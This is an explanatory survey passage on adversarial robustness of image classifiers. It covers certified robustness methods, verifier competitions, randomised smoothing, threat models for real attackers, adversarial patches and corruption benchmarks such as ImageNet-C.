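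Combining networks involves a similar trade-off. MixedNUTS, a RobustBench entry that mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The best single network with the same robust architecture and amount of synthetic data reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture's clean accuracy is therefore about two points higher and its robust accuracy about one point lower.

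*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reports that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by about ten points. The drop is slightly smaller in the figures for its two smaller networks, from 80.36% to 72.34% for one and from 81.71% to 74.04% for the other.

Some recent papers claim to have eliminated the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, write that their method, which reduces a network's reliance on misleading backgrounds, "breaks the conventional clean-robust trade-off" because it improves both scores over comparable baselines. Extra data also improves both scores, but the β experiment shows that a trade-off between them can remain afterwards. To show that the trade-off was gone, researchers would have to compare a robust network with an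 ordinarily trained one that had the same architecture, data and computing budget, and find no loss of clean accuracy.

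## Certified robustness

The robust accuracies in the previous section are based on attacks that failed, but those attacks may have missed harmful changes. A certificate rules this out for a single image because it is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label.

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. An image without a proof counts as a failure even if nobody can attack it, so

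certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. A network trained on attacked images may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

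A verifier is a program that searches for these proofs. A complete verifier eventually finds a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Practical methods therefore start with loose bounds that are quick to compute and tighten them where necessary.

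### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network has two neurons, each of which computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU):

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.7)

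h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, is

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.05

On the unaltered picture the margin is 0.3 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the label is correct. A certificate requires m to stay above zero for every permitted change. The intervals are:

1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The first sum lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h₁.
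3. The second sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is at least 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.15.

The lower bound is negative, so it does not prove robustness, but it is not evidence of an attack either. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which requires both pixels to be 0.4, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, and no picture can meet both requirements. An interval does not show which pixel values produced it, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer in a deep network.

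Interval bounds are still useful for training because they take little compute. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that if the training loss uses the worst scores the intervals allow, a network can learn weights that keep the intervals fairly tight.

### Linear bounds and branching

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the pixels by bounding each neuron with a linear function of its inputs. In the example, the first sum is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. The second sum can have either sign. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which gives

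h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

Substituting this into the margin gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.7) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85

The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. This is tighter than −0.15, but still not a proof.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by treating the two signs of the second sum as separate cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05.
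- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the label cannot change. A network with k neurons of uncertain sign has up to 2ᵏ cases, so verification time can grow exponentially with k. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing a linear lower bound on the margin for each case and splitting it further only if the bound is still negative.

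### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and nine additional ones. (VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026.)

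The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two techniques above. It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent and feeds the conditions of each case back into the bounds. It solved 2,575 questions on the regular benchmarks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 solved. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Solved |
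|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The aircraft benchmark gives some idea of progress. When its designers first verified these networks, some questions took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 questions within 116 seconds each.

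The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it came with only 18 questions, covering changes that ranged from a single pixel to the whole picture. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their questions at a budget of only 1/255. The percentages are also not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which itself proposed both CIFAR benchmarks and the TinyImageNet one, had removed images that basic linear bounds could already certify. Verifiers now appear to handle convolutional networks with a few million parameters at small budgets, and larger ones in favourable cases. By comparison, the record networks of the previous section have over 300 million parameters and a budget of 8/255.

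Verifiers can also be wrong. In a benchmark called SoundnessBench, all 50 properties had hidden counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and a tool called CORA for 18. The organisers scored the competition twice, because rounding differences made some counterexamples work on one computer but not on another. The false proofs earned points when a counterexample had to work exactly on the organisers' machines, but lost 150 points each when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Allowing this tolerance also moved a tool called NNV from first place to last on CIFAR-100, where 19 of its 190 reported proofs were wrong. The winner had no recorded errors on the regular benchmarks under either rule, although its developers had also designed SoundnessBench.

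### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A different approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. Write F(x) for the list of class scores. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every picture x and every change δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The certified radius follows from this inequality and the margin M between the two highest scores:

1. A change δ moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂.
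2. The most damaging use of that distance is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up equally, by L‖δ‖₂/√2 each.
3. The margin then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖₂.
4. The label therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L).

Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 has a margin of 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.24. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on the same image, yet its decision boundary is about 0.07 away. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known.

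The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on L. For multiplication by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and for ReLU it is 1. In an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero, so designers force every layer to have a constant of 1. One method learns an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is always orthogonal and so never stretches its input. The training loss also has to penalise margins below √2 · L · ε, because otherwise the certificates would be valid but their radii would be too small to be useful.

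This kind of certificate requires a single forward pass, so the method can scale further than branch-and-bound. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ₂ radius of 1. At that radius, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 pixel values can move each by only 0.66/255.

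Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Several researchers have designed replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Certified robustness through a Lipschitz constraint requires the constraint to hold everywhere, not just at the points checked. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalised violations at random points near the training images. One of their MNIST networks kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained networks collapsed. Checking random points can miss violations, so the paper describes this robustness as empirical rather than certified.

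### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers and Lipschitz methods both need to know the weights. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, which makes it usable at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the original network, called the base classifier, returns most often when the picture carries random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. To certify a picture x:

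1. Classify a small number of noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh, much larger set of noisy copies and count how many come out as A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The full formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. Setting p_B to its maximum, 1 − p_A, gives the shorter version.

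The argument for the formula compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one centred on x and the other on the attacked picture x + δ. The base classifier assigns at least a share p of the first cloud to class A. The question is how small A's share of the second cloud could be. The base classifier could be any function, so the proof has to assume the worst, which is that its region for A consists of the pictures that are most typical of the first cloud relative to the second. For Gaussian noise, these are all the pictures on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ (a consequence of the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics). The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, in the direction of δ. Moving the centre of the cloud towards it reduces A's share to

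Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Brau and colleagues point out that this is another Lipschitz certificate. Smoothing gives the quantity Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies come out as A. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound p is about 0.9, and

R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64

To convert this into an ℓ∞ guarantee, note that moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by ε gives an ℓ₂ distance of ε√3,072. The ℓ₂ radius therefore guarantees only

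0.64 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0116 ≈ 2.9/255

in the ℓ∞ norm. Reaching the usual budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ₂ radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5 the base classifier would have to return A for at least 99.975% of the noisy copies. On an ImageNet picture, the radius of 0.64 guarantees only 0.42/255.

The guarantee is also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average, or about ten in the CIFAR-10 test set. More copies allow larger radii. If the classifier labels every copy A, 1,000 copies give a radius of at most 1.23 at σ = 0.5, and 100,000 copies give at most 1.91. Certifying one picture with 100,000 copies takes 100,000 forward passes, compared with one for a Lipschitz network. Researchers are trying to reduce this computation, but even *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), a paper on a faster variant, used 10,000 copies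 on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 100,000 on a small graphics board.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image. The hybrid network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reached 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.75, with σ at either 0.25 or 0.5. At a radius of 2.0, its reported certified accuracy was 8.52% with the smaller σ and 12.5% with the larger. The standard formula cannot produce those last two figures, since it gives a radius of at most 0.95 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples. They must depend on another certificate, so they are not comparable with results from ordinary smoothing.

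### Denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise, so smoothing normally requires a classifier trained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids that training by putting a denoiser (a diffusion model in later work) in front of an existing classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser and then the classifier. The vote and the formula for R stay the same.

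The certificate remains valid because the proof holds for any base classifier, here the denoiser and classifier together. A bad denoiser lowers p, and with it the radius, but cannot invalidate the proof. The treatment of each copy closely resembles the diffusion purification that failed under stronger attacks, but that defence had no proven bound, so its claimed robustness depended entirely on which attacks people had tried.

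*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that diffusion-based certification still had the highest ImageNet accuracies in its comparison. Its own method ran 9 to 12 times faster and outperformed every other method except the diffusion models.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, RobustBench lists one network with a certified figure, trained in 2020 with a mixture of interval and CROWN bounds:

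| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

The gap between the best certified and the best empirical figure in the table is about 41 points. Most of it arises because training for tight bounds leaves the CROWN-IBP network much less able to tell the classes apart. Of every 10,000 test images, the network gets 5,527 wrong with no attack and another 1,209 wrong under attack. Only 40 are classified correctly under attack but lack a proof, so loose bounds are not the main cause. The network also has only five layers. Small networks are still the norm in this line of work, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network for consistency with recent papers.

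The 2020 figure is no longer the best. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for certified accuracy at this budget, so the true gap is smaller than 41 points. More training data should narrow it further. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Synthetic images have also helped certified networks, as they helped adversarially trained ones.

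The 2024 network's robust accuracy of 73.71% could fall if someone finds a better attack, while the certified network's 32.24% can only rise, barring an error in the verifier. But a user who needs correct labels would be unlikely to choose the certified network, because it misclassifies more than half of all unaltered pictures. Stronger attacks would also have to reduce the 2024 network's robust accuracy by more than half before the certified network's was higher.

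### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. The ℓ₂ radius of 0.64 from the example does not cover turning one black pixel white, which is a distance of 1.73. Certificates for other kinds of change exist, but their range can be very small. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a classifier keeps its label when a camera moves through a room. The winning tool proved 94 of 100 such properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

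A certificate also does not establish that the label is right. Brau and colleagues stress that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking predictions against the test images' correct labels, but images in actual use have no such labels. Stability can even be a fault, because some changes within the usual budget alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, and a network certified over that budget must keep the old label.

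Certified accuracy on a test set also does not guarantee anything about pictures of a different kind. A user can compute a new radius for each new picture, but the radius does not show whether the picture belongs to any of the known classes, because the theorems apply to any list of pixel values, including random noise. If the base classifier labels nearly all noisy versions of a meaningless pattern "cat", smoothing will certify "cat" with a large radius.

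Finally, the proofs apply to a mathematical function, but a deployed classifier is a program inside a larger system. The threat model excludes attackers who tamper with the weights, the camera or the software that acts on the label. The certifying program may also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than this figure allows. The power method, a common way to estimate how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this error by approaching the value from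 above, but rounding errors can still invalidate a certificate.

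## Threats beyond small pixel changes: corruptions, patches and images that fool people

Certificates and robust accuracy scores usually cover only changes inside a norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of the original. The ball is easier to define than the set of changes that preserve a picture's content, and therefore its correct label, but it is an imperfect substitute. It excludes some changes that are hard for a person to notice, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which for most images is a large change in any of the usual norms. At the usual values of ε, it also includes some changes that alter what people see.

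### What real attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, from the tightest restriction to the loosest:

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives a random image and may alter it only in ways that nobody can detect.
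- **Content-preserving change.** The alteration may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything that looks real will do, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and the guards.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may build the input from scratch but has to deliver something with it, such as the advertisement in a spam image.
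- **Unconstrained input.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone may show its camera anything at all.

They could think of plausible cases for every category except the first, which most closely matches the rules used in well over fifty defence papers. Stealth often helps, but an attacker who cannot succeed with an invisible change can usually make a more visible one or start from another picture.

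Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes larger than it was designed to resist. The network had withstood many attacks that stayed within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so the digits stayed legible, and accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, and needed a median of six queries and no knowledge of the network.

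In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong, so a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images makes the attack easier. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network on RobustBench misclassifies 5.2% of clean images, and the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.9%. An attacker would need about 19 tries on average against the first and 8 against the second.

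Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. For security, he argued, the number of errors counts for less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them between models. He proposed weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers actually appear. If a defence costs c points of clean accuracy and gains r points under attack, it pays off when attackers account for more than this share of the inputs:

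c / (c + r)

For the 2017 network the share is 7.64 / (7.64 + 44.04), or about 15%. For the 2024 record network it is 1.5%, because that network loses little clean accuracy. The undefended network used for comparison is small, and against one with perfect clean accuracy the 2024 network's share would be 7.9%. By this measure the objection from clean accuracy is much weaker than it was in 2018, at least for attackers who stay within the norm ball.

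### The norm ball as a minimal test

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem. It is easy to score because every point in the ball is given the same label as the image at its centre, so nobody has to label the attacked images. The hope was that a solution would generalise to other attacks. By 2018 the best defences were optimised directly for the score, but they did not seem to generalise.

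Carlini and colleagues defended the norm ball the following year as a minimal test, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". This is compatible with most of the criticism, since Gilmer and colleagues objected to security claims based on the norm ball but accepted that there can be other reasons to study small perturbations. But a minimal test is mainly informative when a classifier fails it, so raising robust accuracy from 60% to 70% gives little reason to think that a deployed system is harder to attack.

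### Do the labels still fit?

Reusing the original labels for attacked images is correct only if no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three researchers from the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, chose a class for each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three researchers then classified the original versions.

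GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly. The people averaged about 64%, which was 25% below their accuracy on the originals. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

They used this to estimate that roughly 10% of AutoAttack images no longer fit their labels. They also judged each image individually, counting it as valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

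| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The test was small, and the judges belonged to the team whose hypothesis it tested. People also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so three or four percentage points of their estimated 9.5% error would have occurred without any attack. However, AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

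Even if the true share is nearer 6% than 10%, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. To reach it, a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture in which people see another animal. The record network's 73.71% is about 81% of the estimated human score, so its gap to human performance is smaller than its gap to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. A fixed list would be only approximate, though, because AutoAttack tailors its changes to the network under test and would spoil a different set of images for another network.

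Other evidence also suggests that changes within the 8/255 budget can alter what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on the multi-resolution defence of Fort and Lakshminarayanan. In an informal test, most people agreed with the network that an altered house was a road, and they consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. Changes of this size aren't invisible either, since in the trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at spotting attacked images at small budgets but much better at 8/255.

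### Perturbations that mislead people

Whether a perturbed image fools people, or simply becomes a picture of something else, depends partly on how long they look at it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations using ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 32/255. They then showed 38 people the images, each for about 65 milliseconds, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

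A perturbation might cause errors just by making the picture harder to see, so the experiment included two controls. In the first, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its relation to the image. People made more mistakes with the upright version. In the second, neither available answer was right, such as when an aeroplane was perturbed towards "dog" and the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups of images. With unlimited time they generally saw the original class, so the perturbations had misled quick perception without changing what the images showed.

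*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. In the experiments, 119 people saw images for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine answers. At an ℓ₂ budget of 30, about 90% of responses no longer matched the original class. When the perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

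Gaziv and colleagues call this budget low because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 and random changes of size 30 do not alter how people classify images. But it is ten times the budget used to train the network. Spread evenly, it moves each colour value by about 20/255, five times RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. The experiment therefore does not show that the standard ImageNet test has the same labelling problem as CIFAR-10. But it also explains why that problem grew as defences improved. To fool a robust network, an attacker increasingly has to draw features of another class, which people can see too.

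Researchers disagree about whether people and networks share these weaknesses. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that they do to some extent. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered, and fell almost to chance with controls for those choices. That result is a good reason to distrust experiments with hand-picked images, but it casts less doubt on the findings of Gaziv and colleagues, who drew their starting images at random and whose effect appeared only with robust networks.

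### Patches and altered road signs

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers a small part of the scene and makes a classifier ignore the rest. Unlike an ordinary perturbation, it does not depend on one particular image. An attacker can make one as follows:

1. Start with a random pattern and choose a target class.
2. Paste the pattern into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles.
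3. Average the slopes of the loss for the target class over all these pictures, and adjust the pattern to lower the loss.
4. Repeat until the pattern works almost anywhere, then print it.

Step 3 averages over random transformations, the technique that also defeated the randomised defences of 2018. Brown and colleagues published the best-known patch in 2017. It makes networks output the label "toaster" and, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, also looks somewhat like a toaster to people.

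Norm-based tests reveal almost nothing about robustness to patches. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of an ImageNet picture, but it can change some colour values by the full range, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 limits each change to 4/255 of that range.

Perturbations can also work on physical objects. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and Evtimov and colleagues caused misclassification by physically altering stop signs. The stop sign became the standard illustration of the danger to self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues think it a poor one. They argue that the altered signs were far from subtle, and that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. They also note that designers of self-driving cars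 already have to deal with signs that have blown down and road signs printed on shirts. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers may have little financial motive to harm such cars.

These arguments concern which attack a sensible criminal would choose, and they do not show that patches fail. A sticker that passes for graffiti might stay in place much longer than a bag. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can remain in use for longer, but they deny that such an attack has to be imperceptible.

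Some digital attacks have no norm limit but are still meant to produce natural-looking pictures, for instance by changing colours or textures. *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark with more than 30,000 ratings from online volunteers and paid workers, found that people could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, although the attacks' designers have often called the results imperceptible. Attacks that fooled networks more often were not harder for people to notice.

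### Attacks that the defender did not train on

A defender rarely knows in advance which attack will come. Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-UA in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). It is a set of attacks, including four new ones, that a network must not have been trained on. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to these attacks. A later version of the benchmark raised the number of new attacks to eighteen.

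Carlini criticised the DEEPSEC benchmark partly for attacking defences outside the threat models they were trained for. An unforeseen attack of this kind cannot refute a claim of robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but it can show users how little that claim covers.

How far robustness carries over even from one norm to another depends on details that the standard score barely reflects. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein trained networks only against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, then tested them in two other norms, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ (the sum of the absolute changes). They also replaced the networks' first layer, which shrinks the image abruptly, with a "convolutional stem" that shrinks it over several layers.

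| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The stem added only 0.9 points to the first network's ℓ∞ score but about ten points to its score in each norm it had not been trained on. A ranking by ℓ∞ alone would not have reflected most of the benefit.

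Defenders can also train against several norms together. One method attacks each image in the ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms and trains on whichever attack causes the highest loss. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that this was usually the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ₁ attack caused the highest loss three to four times less often, and the ℓ₂ attack almost never did. The paper proves that, for a linear classifier, training against ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ attacks is enough to give robustness within a suitable ℓ₂ budget too. Training against only these two norms saves computation, but it doesn't protect against patches or rotations.

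### Average attack or worst attack

A single robustness figure can mean very different things when there are several attacks. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images and still labels seven correctly under a small ℓ∞ change, six under a rotation and five with a patch.

- Its average accuracy over the attacks is 60%.
- Its accuracy under the most damaging single attack is 50%.
- If only two images survive all three attacks, its accuracy is 20% against an attacker who picks the worst attack for each image.

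An average describes a world in which attacks arrive at random, but an attacker who can try all three will get the last result.

MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, compares 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri's summary, average robustness had improved, but worst-case robustness was below random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar, since in a ten-class task with equal classes, a program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

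However, as with the norm ball, we need to check that people can still recognise the picture in the worst case. If the strongest settings destroy its content, people would fail too, and a low score is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most damage to pictures involves no attacker. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several types of noise and blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

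Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of a reference model, AlexNet. For corruption c, with E for the error rate at severity s,

CE_c = Σₛ E(network, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Here is one corruption with invented error rates:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
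|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Reference | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 4.0 |

CE = 2.5 / 4.0 = 62.5%

The network makes 62.5% as many errors as the reference, AlexNet, but its error rate on this corruption is 50%. An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. A lower value is better, and a network worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

A network can also improve its mCE simply by becoming more accurate on clean images. A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts the clean error at each severity before dividing. If the clean errors here are 0.20 for the network and 0.44 for the reference, the relative figure is

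(2.5 − 5 × 0.20) / (4.0 − 5 × 0.44) = 1.5 / 1.8 ≈ 83%

Much of the apparent advantage in this example therefore came from better clean accuracy. RobustBench does not use the reference model and, as Croce and colleagues describe, reports plain accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities.

Corruption robustness measures average performance, so a good score does not rule out rare failures that an attacker could find. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial high-dimensional dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model's test error was below one in a hundred million. They still consider reducing errors on noisy images a necessary step towards resisting attackers who are allowed to make visible changes.

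### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and what carries over

Two further test sets use uncorrupted pictures. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong. They call the photographs "natural adversarial examples", but the network's mistakes on them are ordinary errors in the sense used here. The selection also makes ResNet-50 score especially badly, so when another network does better, that is partly because its weaknesses are different. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. It tests whether a network recognises a shape without the usual photographic texture. Both sets show objects that are on the network's list of labels, whereas anomaly detectors are meant to flag unfamiliar objects that are not on the list.

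Improving a network's performance on one of these tests does not reliably improve it on another. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and contrast changes. This may be because small adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, so training against them teaches a network to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

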